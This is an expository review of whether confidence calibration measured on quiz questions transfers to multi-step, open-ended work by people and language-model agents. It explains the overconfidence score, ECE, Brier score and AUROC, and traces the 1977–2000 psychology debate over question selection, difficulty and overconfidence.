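# Does calibration on quiz questions carry over to consequential open-ended tasks?

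## How confidence is scored, and what it would mean for calibration to transfer

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person assigns a probability of 80% to many statements, about 80% of them will be true. The same standard applies to a weather forecaster, a doctor estimating the chance of a disease, and a language model reporting how sure it is of an answer. Calibration has to be judged over many statements, so one false statement held at 70% doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, gives the example of someone who is clearly miscalibrated because they assign 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true.

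In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, made an early proposal that forecasters attach a probability to each weather prediction. Psychologists later studied such probabilities in the laboratory, and computer scientists now apply much the same measures to language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if one expresses doubt about its wrong answers and the other expresses equal confidence in all its answers.

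Most of the evidence on calibration comes from quizzes, which are sets of short questions with known answers. Quizzes are cheap, and researchers can grade thousands of answers quickly. But people most need to rely on confidence about other things, such as whether a treatment will work or whether a program that an AI system spent hours writing will run. How far the quiz evidence applies to those cases depends partly on which score is used and partly on what it means for calibration to "carry over".

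### The quiz test

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, ran a typical test with 35 people and 500 questions. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. Participants picked an answer and then wrote down the probability that it was correct, from 0.50 to 1.0 (complete certainty). The scale starts at 0.50 because someone guessing blindly between two options will be right about half the time.

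Other formats use the whole range from 0 to 1. A researcher can present one statement ("absinthe is a precious stone") and ask how likely it is to be true, or ask an open question and let people supply the answer. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, dropped the 50% floor for a different reason. Their participants compared the distances of two lines from a central mark, and in pilot runs many said they sometimes knew, just after responding, that they had made an error. They could not report this on a scale from 50% to 100%. When the scale went down to zero, they used the lower half on about a tenth of trials. The floor matters for transfer too, because the right report on difficult work is often that the attempt will probably fail.

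To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many answers, sorts them into bins by stated confidence (0.60 to 0.69, for instance), calculates the share correct in each bin, and plots that share against the bin's mean confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the 1980 test, the twelve participants with no training in probability judgment said they were completely certain of 22.4% of their answers and were right on 85% of those, so the last point on their curve lies 0.15 below the diagonal.

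A stable calibration curve requires a lot of data. In preliminary simulations by Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person who says 0.2 where 0.35 would be right, and 0.8 where 0.7 would be right, could have up to an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test. For medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. Samples this large are easy to get from quizzes but usually not from large projects or difficult diagnoses.

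### Four scores

The simplest summary is the overconfidence score:

Overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

A negative value means underconfidence. The untrained group in the 1980 test had a mean confidence of 0.741 and got 0.684 of the questions right, a difference of +0.057. Eight participants who knew the research on overconfidence scored −0.068, apparently because they overcorrected.

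Errors in opposite directions cancel in this score. Suppose someone says 90% on half the questions and gets 80% of them right, then says 60% on the other half and gets 70% right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the overconfidence score is zero, although every number the person gave was ten points off. The expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this by taking the size of the gap within each bin before averaging:

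ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, aₘ the share of those that are correct, and cₘ their mean confidence. In the example the ECE is 0.10. The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report the overconfidence score beside it. The ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bin edges. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

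The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything yields 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts, which Baranski and Petrusic set out as follows (the split is exact when all answers in a bin carry the same confidence):

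Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

A Brier score combines calibration error, resolution and outcome variance. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Resolution measures how far the success rates in the bins differ from the overall rate. Outcome variance is a(1 − a), where a is the overall success rate, so it depends only on how often the answers are right. Because this variance is largest when a is one half, a Brier score can get worse merely because the success rate has moved towards one half.

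The last score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures:

AUROC = P(a random success received more confidence than a random failure) + ½ P(the two received the same)

An AUROC of 1 means that every success received higher confidence than every failure, while guessing would produce 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model whose confidence never rises above 0.001 but whose AUROC is perfect.

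### A forecaster who always says 70%

A forecaster who says 70% about every item and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of 0. Her AUROC is 0.5, because she gives every item the same confidence. If she keeps saying 70% on tasks where she succeeds 30% of the time, her ECE rises to 0.40. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, a constant confidence q and a success rate a give an ECE of |a − q| and a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). Her Brier score therefore rises from 0.21 to 0.37. The outcome variance is 0.21 in both settings, so even though she reports the same confidence throughout, the whole increase of 0.16 is calibration error.

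Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe someone with the opposite profile. She gets 60% of a set of general-knowledge questions right, and puts 90% on each answer that is correct and 80% on each that is wrong. The four scores for both people work out like this:

| | Always 70%, succeeds on 70% | Always 70%, succeeds on 30% | Fleming and Lau's example |
|---|---|---|---|
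| Overconfidence score | 0 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The person in the last column has nearly as bad an ECE as the constant forecaster on hard tasks. Her Brier score is also worse than the 0.24 that someone would get by answering 60% to all the same questions. Yet her reports are far more useful to anyone who knows that she says "90%" when she is right and "80%" when she is wrong, because they can tell exactly which of her answers are wrong. The constant forecaster's reports can't be used this way because they are the same for every answer.

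Constant confidence can also be a problem in practice. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training might learn to state the overall success rate as their confidence every time, which would give them excellent calibration but convey nothing about individual cases. Something similar can happen with language models. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a confidence method with low ECE whose AUROC fell behind when labelled data were scarce, apparently because its confidence mostly reflected average accuracy.

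### Four things that might carry over

"Calibration transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

In one sense, calibration transfers if average confidence still matches the success rate on the new tasks. This match depends on both the forecaster and the tasks, so it can break when only the tasks change. It can also occur by luck. In the 1980 test, people who had earlier gone through calibration training had the best-calibrated answers, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff declined to conclude that they were better judges. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard–easy effect), and the test may have been about as difficult as the questions in their training. Yang and colleagues make a related point about models. If two models are certain of every answer, the more accurate one will have the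 lower ECE, even though both express the same confidence.

A model can rank likely successes above likely failures even when its average confidence is too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment were recommended above a predicted risk of 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

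Ranking performance can also change with the tasks. A mixture of trivial and nearly impossible tasks is easier to rank than a set of tasks of similar difficulty. *Model-Based ROC Curve*, a paper on medical risk prediction, treats this "case mix" as one of two reasons a model's discrimination changes in a new sample. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will usually appear better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easier.

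A recalibration formula, fitted to past answers and their outcomes, can correct a forecaster's inaccurate confidence numbers. The formula might carry over even though the raw numbers do not. For the constant forecaster on hard tasks, the formula is "replace 70% with 30%". It works perfectly on those tasks, but on the quiz it produces an ECE of 0.40 again, this time from underconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted in 1976 that anyone using such a formula would need to be quite sure that the real world matches the test in difficulty. They also relayed the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that experts who suspect someone is adjusting their judgments may start adjusting them in response.

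Finally, transfer could mean that an improvement gained by training carries over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people eleven sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback. Calibration improved, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The gain generalized modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. We would expect this result if trainees had mostly learned to shift their stated confidence by an amount that suited the practice questions, but it doesn't prove that they did.

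### From quizzes to consequential work

The most obvious difference between consequential work and a quiz is that the work has many steps that depend on one another. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools and reacting to the results. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) treats the whole course of the agent's task as the unit to be scored, since an early error can spoil the final outcome. An agent's calibration on each step does not determine its calibration on the whole task. Suppose a task needs ten steps to go right, and each goes right 95% of the time, exactly as the agent predicts. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. If they all occur in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no run contains more than one, it succeeds 50% of the time. The agent is perfectly calibrated on the individual steps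 in all three cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the argument formally: success over a whole task depends on the probability of each step given everything before it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a quiz answer as the special case of a task with one step.

Much of this work also has no fixed set of answers. Every score above needs a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each item. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that both are hard to define when many different reports or designs would be acceptable. There is no single correct text whose probability one could read from the model, and marking a long answer "correct" or "incorrect" discards most of what a reader would want to know about it.

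Verdicts may also come late or remain in dispute. Whether an agent's third step was good can depend on what happens at the thirtieth. Reviewers can disagree about whether a finished report is any good, and then part of the measured calibration error comes from the grading. Delay also affects whether forecasters should expect to be calibrated at all. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, on a set of events they regard as interchangeable, they should expect it only if they also regard the events as independent, which steps in one project seldom are.

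Errors on quizzes and errors in real decisions can also differ in their consequences. Believing that absinthe is a precious stone harms nobody. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a doctor choosing between two treatments, the first of which is better if the probability of a certain disease is at least 0.4. A doctor who says 0.45 but should have said 0.35 gives the wrong treatment, while one who says 0.85 instead of 0.75 makes the same choice either way. Lichtenstein and colleagues also cite work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards indicating that fairly large errors do little harm in most real decisions. An average such as ECE gives all these gaps the same weight, so it may overstate or understate the harm.

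Finally, a quiz is a fixed list of questions, whereas the mix of cases in real work is usually unknown. Disease rates differ between hospitals and change over the years, and Van Calster and colleagues list such differences among the main reasons risk models lose their calibration in a new place. For a novel engineering project, it may not even be clear which past projects it should be compared with (its reference class), so there may be no success rate for a forecaster's 70% estimate to match.

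The question is which of the four kinds of transfer, if any, occurs under these conditions, and whether the answer is the same for people and language models.

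## Quiz experiments find overconfidence, and question selection is blamed, 1977–1991

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the 500-question test described above, published a series of experiments on whether people who know more are also better judges of what they know. Two of the tasks were so hard that people could do little more than guess. In the first, participants judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, with mean confidence of 68%, according to Plous's textbook chapter *Overconfidence*. In the second, they studied market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with mean confidence of 65%. The overconfidence scores were +0.15 for the drawings and +0.18 for the stocks.

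A little knowledge improved calibration. In their 1976 review of the experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a task in which people judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. Participants who had first studied ten similar samples labelled with the writer's origin got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

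On general-knowledge tests, the best-informed participants were clearly underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least-informed were clearly overconfident on the hardest. To check whether this hard–easy effect came from mixing easy and hard questions in one long test, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a short easy test to 45 new people and a short hard test to 48 others. The calibration curves hardly changed. People lowered their confidence when questions got harder, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Plous puts the point where overconfidence turns into underconfidence at about 80% correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put it nearer 75%.

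Expertise made no difference to calibration beyond raising the share of correct answers. Psychology graduate students got 76% right on both 50 psychology questions and 50 general-knowledge questions, and they were no better calibrated on their own subject.

Most quizzes were hard enough to produce overconfidence. Participants answering the 1977 general-knowledge questions averaged 72.4% confidence but only 63.8% accuracy, according to *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, a later comparison of Chinese, Japanese and American participants. Psychologists came to treat overconfidence as a basic human bias and looked for its cause in how people think.

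### A biased search for reasons

Participants might have seemed overconfident because they misunderstood the scale or weren't trying. Plous describes experiments in which Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein asked for odds instead of probabilities. When people put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Neither a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities nor betting for money removed the overconfidence. In one version, 13 of 19 participants agreed to bet on answers that they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, and all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

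Fischhoff reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence in 1982 and found that rewards, warnings, clearer instructions and different response formats had done little. Training with feedback did better, but only on some tasks. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) added that the few procedures that worked may have done so only by hinting to people which way to move their answers.

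Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people are overconfident because they settle on an answer, look mainly for reasons that support it, and pay little attention to reasons against it. If so, making people write down both kinds of reason should reduce overconfidence. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the usual way, then ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each option and rating the strength of each reason. The overconfidence score fell from +0.091 to +0.028, and the Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

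This was a large improvement, but much of it came from better answers. Mean confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The exercise seems to have made people think harder about the questions as well as about their confidence.

The second experiment tested the explanation more precisely. About 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason barely changed overconfidence (+0.098 without it, +0.094 with it), as Koriat and colleagues expected if people already think of such reasons unprompted. Writing a contradicting reason reduced overconfidence from +0.074 to +0.052. That drop was not statistically significant, but the improvement in calibration error was. Writing one reason of each kind should also have helped, but it brought no significant improvement, and Koriat and colleagues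 said they did not fully understand why.

The strongest evidence for their account comes from the reasons people gave in the first experiment. Confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56) and was unrelated to the total strength of the reasons against it (0.00). People seem to neglect contrary evidence when they state their confidence. But this bias should also affect easy questions, and people were underconfident on those.

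### From a cue to a confidence judgment

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, looked for the cause of overconfidence in the questions instead. They assumed that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of some class of things they know about. Their theory covers quick judgments, such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, rather than long reflection.

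A person first tries to answer from memory. Asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more people, someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 and Bonn more than 290,000 will answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Memory is fallible, so some of these answers will be wrong. But most questions can't be settled this way. In a study by Allwood and Montgomery, people simply knew the answer to about 19% of general-knowledge questions.

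If memory fails, the person thinks of the two cities as members of a larger class, such as all cities in Germany. This reference class determines which facts are useful as cues. For example, having a football team in the Bundesliga, the top national division, is a good cue for German cities because larger cities are more likely to have one, but it is useless for comparing Hyderabad with Islamabad.

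The validity of the football-team cue is a conditional probability:

Cue validity = P(city a is larger than city b | a has a team and b does not)

The person tries cues in order, starting with the most valid, and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team in the Bundesliga, so the football cue does not separate them. Neither do several others, such as whether only one of the cities is a state capital or whether one has a shorter licence plate code. Eventually the person may recall that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. This favours Bonn, but only weakly, because Bonn was well known as a small capital. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and reports 50%.

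People use the same cue to choose an answer and to set their confidence in it. Someone who believes that a city with a team is larger than a city without one in 90% of pairs will choose the city with the team and say "90%". She will be well calibrated if the true figure is close to 90%. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated that figure for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

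They then assumed that people's estimates of cue validity are, on average, about right in familiar environments. They based this on experiments suggesting that people register how often things occur with very little effort. They called the assumption bold, and their whole account depends on it, because people whose estimates were far off would be miscalibrated even on a fair sample of questions.

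Gigerenzer and colleagues call the 91% figure the cue's "ecological validity", a term they took from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It means how reliably a cue points to the truth in a particular environment. Brunswik measured it with correlations, but Gigerenzer and colleagues preferred conditional probabilities because a cue can predict city size better than city size predicts the cue. Today the phrase usually means how closely a test resembles real conditions. A city quiz taken at a desk has little ecological validity in today's sense, even though the football cue has a validity of 0.91 in Brunswik's sense. Conversely, a very realistic test could consist mostly of cases in which normally reliable cues fail.

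### How the choice of questions creates overconfidence

Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that general-knowledge tests are full of such cases. They give the example of asking whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong. Someone who judges by climate would probably pick New York. A test writer is likely to include this question but unlikely to ask whether Berlin is farther north than Rome, because everybody would get that right.

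Suppose that a cue gives the right answer in 80 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of cities. A person who relies on it, and knows how good it is, says "80%" every time. On all 100 pairs her overconfidence score is zero. Now a quiz writer keeps the 20 pairs on which the cue misleads, because they are interesting, and adds 20 of the ordinary ones. She uses the same cue and again says "80%" every time, but she gets only 20 of the 40 right:

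| | 100 random pairs | 40 pairs in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Proportion correct | 80% | 50% |
| Overconfidence score | 0 | +0.30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Nothing about her reasoning has changed. A much milder preference for surprising questions is enough to produce a noticeable effect. If a cue has validity v, and the writer is k times as likely to keep a misleading pair as an ordinary one, then on average

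Proportion correct ≈ v / (v + k(1 − v))

In the example, v is 0.8 and k is 4. If k were 2, accuracy would be about 67% and the overconfidence score would be +0.13, which is roughly typical of quizzes. If the writer instead preferred ordinary pairs by a factor of 2 (k = ½), accuracy would be about 89% and the same person would look underconfident.

Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned in 1976 that nobody can be perfectly calibrated on "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and they recommended using many questions to guard against this. More questions help if the misleading items got in by accident, but not if the writer consistently favors surprising answers, because then 500 questions will be as unrepresentative as 50. Koriat and colleagues used at least one question that only 32% of people had answered correctly, well below the 50% expected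 from guessing.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had also considered misleading questions, such as one on which only 4.8% of their participants knew that most of the world's cacao came from Africa rather than South America. Some people also gave extreme odds on wrong answers to questions that were not deceptive, though far less often, so the three concluded that misleading items did not explain extreme overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that no question is misleading in itself, and that a quiz is misleading if a cue fails more often in it than in the reference class. Researchers can test this claim by defining a reference class and drawing questions from it at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues believed that no study of confidence in general knowledge had yet done so.

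### 300 city pairs and 50 general-knowledge questions

For the representative sample in their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The selected sample was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions and gave a confidence between 50% and 100% for each answer.

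Participants showed the usual overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions, where they were 66.7% confident on average and 52.9% correct. The overconfidence disappeared on the city questions, where they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% on the city questions.

These students might have been better judges of cities than of miscellaneous facts. To check, Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 city questions, each matched in difficulty to one of the 50 general-knowledge questions. They published the result only as a calibration curve, which lies well below the diagonal, like the curve for general knowledge. So the subject matter did not explain the difference. But this comparison can't show whether the questions produced overconfidence because they were misleading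 or because they were hard, since a set chosen to match a hard quiz is also hard.

The experiment also retested two earlier remedies for overconfidence. Half the students read a warning that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, and half of each group could win 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. The warning had no detectable effect on confidence. The prize raised confidence among students who had not read the warning, but they were not right more often. Changing the questions had a much larger effect than either the warning or the prize.

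The second experiment used 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities (210 pairs). To address some objections, the instructions now explicitly asked students to be well calibrated, and half the students could use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, in case the 50% floor had raised their confidence. Only 1.1% of that group's answers were in the lower half of the scale, and their overconfidence did not shrink. The table below gives the averages for both experiments. The last column shows how many answers per 50 the students thought they had got right, as a percentage.

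| Experiment and questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Students' estimate of share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | +0.138 | about 51% |
| First, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.009 | about 53% |
| Second, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | +0.154 | 52.0% |
| Second, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +0.028 | 63.5% |

In both experiments, accuracy was about 19 points higher on the city questions, while confidence was only 4 to 7 points higher. The theory predicts this, since people use cues the same way whether or not someone has picked the questions so that the cues mislead.

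Some overconfidence remained in the second experiment. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident on the city questions, compared with 92 on general knowledge. Among those using the full scale, the overconfidence score on the city questions was +0.037, about three standard errors above zero.

In the first experiment, the near-zero score on the cities was an average in which underconfidence at the low end of the scale offset overconfidence at the high end. Gigerenzer and colleagues give counts for all 27,999 answers in that experiment, about six-sevenths of which concerned cities. If we use the middle of each confidence range, the overconfidence score for all the answers is about +0.01, but the ECE is about 0.07. The experiments therefore show that average confidence can match average accuracy on a fair sample, but not that people are right as often as each stated percentage implies.

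### Confidence in one answer and in fifty

After every 50 questions in the first experiment, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, they estimated about 25, on average only 1.2 below the true figure of 26. Their confidence in the individual answers implied about 33. On the city questions, they underestimated by about 9 answers in every 50.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted both results. They argued that people think of cities when asked about two cities, but of earlier tests when asked about their score. They gave the example of a wine taster whose friend likes to serve him untypical bottles. The taster can be fairly sure about each wine from its flavour and still expect to be wrong more often than his confidence in each one implies, because he knows his friend's habit. If the friend secretly switches to bottles picked at random,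 the taster's confidence in each wine becomes accurate, and his estimate of his total score becomes too low.

The accuracy of the estimates on general knowledge is less impressive than it looks, though, because in the first experiment the students estimated that they had got a little over half right on both sets. Anyone who always says "about half" will be accurate on a quiz where people get about half right. In the second experiment the students' estimates rose from 52.0% to 63.5% for the cities, so they were not ignoring the questions altogether, but the estimates were still well below the 75.3% they got right.

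People also seem to mean something different by "100%" than researchers assume. At the end of the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100%" answers were correct, despite the instruction to match their confidence to the share they got right. In interviews, most explained that they had felt certain of each answer but knew that some must be wrong, and couldn't tell which.

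Gigerenzer and colleagues also questioned whether a gap between confidence and accuracy is an error at all. For frequentist statisticians such as Richard von Mises, probability applies only to long series of events, so confidence in a single answer cannot violate its rules. This may be a good reason to avoid the word "bias", but someone who has to act on another person's "90%" still needs to know how often such statements come true.

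### What the theory predicts about hard and easy questions

If overconfidence depends on how the questions were chosen, difficulty alone should not produce it. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore predicted equal overconfidence on a hard set and an easy set drawn by the same sampling method. They also predicted that the hard–easy effect would reverse, with more overconfidence on the easier set, when the harder set was a fair sample and the easier one contained hand-picked questions.

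They tested these predictions against published results that earlier researchers had found puzzling. Ronis and Yates had compared answers to general-knowledge questions with predictions of basketball games. People were right less often about the basketball games, but all three groups tested were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions. This fits the second prediction, since nobody can select future games for their surprising results. In an experiment by Keren, people identified letters shown briefly or for longer. They got 63.5% right in one condition and 77.2% in the other, and their overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either, as the first prediction requires.

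Lichtenstein and colleagues had reported a similar puzzle in 1976. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, 150 Israeli students with no special training estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Their calibration curve was close to the diagonal for most of its length, and the reviewers could not explain why. The theory may explain this, but 15 events are too few to support a firm conclusion.

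These cases are weaker evidence than the city experiments, because Gigerenzer and colleagues knew the results before they applied the theory to them. The theory also does not explain a result from another of Keren's tasks, in which people looked for a gap in a ring and were considerably underconfident when the gap was large.

They also reinterpreted the experiments on listing reasons. In their theory, the cue that decides the answer is already a supporting reason, so writing it down should change nothing. To find a contradicting reason, people have to keep searching, and the next cue may oppose the answer or support it. If the two are equally likely, average confidence should stay about the same. This prediction fits the small, non-significant drops in overconfidence in the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues. It does not explain the larger improvement in the first, where people spent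 around three minutes on each question, but the theory is about quick judgments and probably does not apply there.

### Juslin's parallel work and the limits of the explanation

The psychologist Peter Juslin developed much the same idea in Uppsala and published it in 1993 and 1994. Hoffrage (2011), who co-wrote the other theory, says in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* that the two were developed independently. In Juslin's version, as Juslin and colleagues later summarized it, people who write questions to test someone's knowledge are drawn to surprising facts, so they include too many questions on which normally sound inferences fail. Confidence should then be about the same on selected and representative samples, but accuracy should be lower on the selected ones. Juslin drew random samples from several domains and found overall overconfidence close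 to zero, so the result did not rest on German cities alone.

The explanation works best where there is an obvious set of items to sample from. Even with cities, someone has to decide which ones to include. Hoffrage describes later work in which he and others varied the minimum population a German city needed to be included. The validity of one cue ranged from 77% to 0% depending on the threshold, so a person who had learned the cue from one set of cities could be badly miscalibrated on a random sample from another. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledged that people could use more than one reference class for most questions, and they left open how people choose.

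They also allowed that people may be overconfident because their beliefs about cues don't fit the environment. This probably matters for the drawings and stocks that began the debate, because few participants could have learned from experience which features distinguish Asian from European children's drawings, or which patterns in a chart precede a rise in price. The theory predicts good calibration only in environments people already know, so it gives no reason to expect it on tasks this unfamiliar, even when the questions are a random sample.

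In the two experiments, the general-knowledge questions were much harder than the city questions. Critics soon argued that difficulty, rather than how the questions were selected, could explain the whole difference in overconfidence.

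## The dispute over difficulty, noise and random sampling, 1992–2000

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that the hard–easy effect alone could have produced the result of the first German cities experiment. Students in that experiment had got about 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions.

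Griffin and Tversky also tried random sampling on harder questions. They drew pairs of American states at random and asked which state in each pair ranked higher on population, voting rate or level of education. According to Juslin and colleagues, people got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rate and 49% on education. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports that their mean confidence on population was 75%, so their overconfidence score was +0.07. They were significantly overconfident on all three topics, and more so on the harder ones.

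Both results contradict the 1991 theory, which predicts no overconfidence on a random sample, however hard the questions are. Defenders could reply that the theory covers only familiar environments, and that few people have had a chance to learn which states have the highest voter turnout or the best-educated residents. This reply is much weaker for the population questions, because the fifty states are a short, complete and well-known list, and people clearly knew something about the answers but were still 7 points too confident.

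### Strong impressions from thin evidence

Griffin and Tversky proposed that people are overconfident because they attend mainly to the strength of evidence rather than its weight. Tversky (1990) draws this distinction in *Decision under Conflict*, a report on the research. The strength of a letter of recommendation is how warm it is, and its weight is how credible the writer is. In a statistical sample, the strength is the proportion observed and the weight is the sample size. If people attend mainly to strength, they should be overconfident when the evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot of weight.

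Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. After h heads and t tails, the odds that the coin favours heads are

Odds = (0.6 / 0.4)^(h − t)

The probability that the coin favours heads depends only on how many more heads than tails come up, so it is 77% after three heads in three tosses and also after 10 heads in 17. But three out of three looks much more convincing. On problems of this kind, people overestimated the probability when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and fairly even.

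In another experiment, people played prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or compete. They were significantly overconfident when predicting the choices of someone they had met briefly, and slightly underconfident when predicting their own. Tversky attributed the difference to people having far more evidence about themselves.

Tversky's final report on the project (1992) adds that the account can explain the effect of difficulty. Someone comparing two states may have a vivid impression of both, whatever the question. If that impression is a good guide to population but a poor guide to voting rates, and she doesn't allow for the difference, she will be more overconfident about voting rates, even if the test writer didn't pick misleading questions.

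### Random samples and personality profiles

Brenner and colleagues found the same pattern in about 25 data sets that Juslin and two co-workers had assembled, all with randomly drawn questions. Overall, average confidence was close to average accuracy. But people were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or less right (by 7 points on average), and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right (by 5 points). Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty was the main cause of overconfidence, though not the only one. They said they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced overconfidence except by making the questions easier.

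They also tested overconfidence outside general knowledge. At Stanford, 206 students rated their own personalities on three scales, such as introvert to extrovert. They then answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences, such as whether they were often late for class, and chose one occupation from each of 28 pairs. Another 39 students saw only a personality profile and predicted the answers. Half of them predicted the answers of one person with that profile and said how confident they were. The other half predicted what most people with the profile had answered and estimated how large that majority was.

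Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%. The gap was larger in a Tel Aviv replication that offered $20 prizes to the five most accurate participants (76.9% against 56.7%). At Stanford, the students who estimated percentages gave nearly the same figures as those who judged one person, although Gigerenzer had argued that overconfidence disappears when people estimate frequencies. Brenner and colleagues replied that estimates of one answer and of a total score differ because people base them on different evidence, and that this difference disappears when the evidence is the same.

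The predictions closely matched other students' judgments of which answer was more typical of each personality type (correlations of 0.96 and 0.89 for the two profiles). Another group, who saw no profile, estimated how common each answer was among students in general, and their estimates matched the real answers better than the predictions did. The predictors would have done better to ignore the profile and rely on what they knew about students.

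This is good evidence that overconfidence extends beyond trivia. It is a weaker test of random sampling, because the researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities instead of drawing them from a defined population. The task was also hard, and both sides expected overconfidence on hard tasks.

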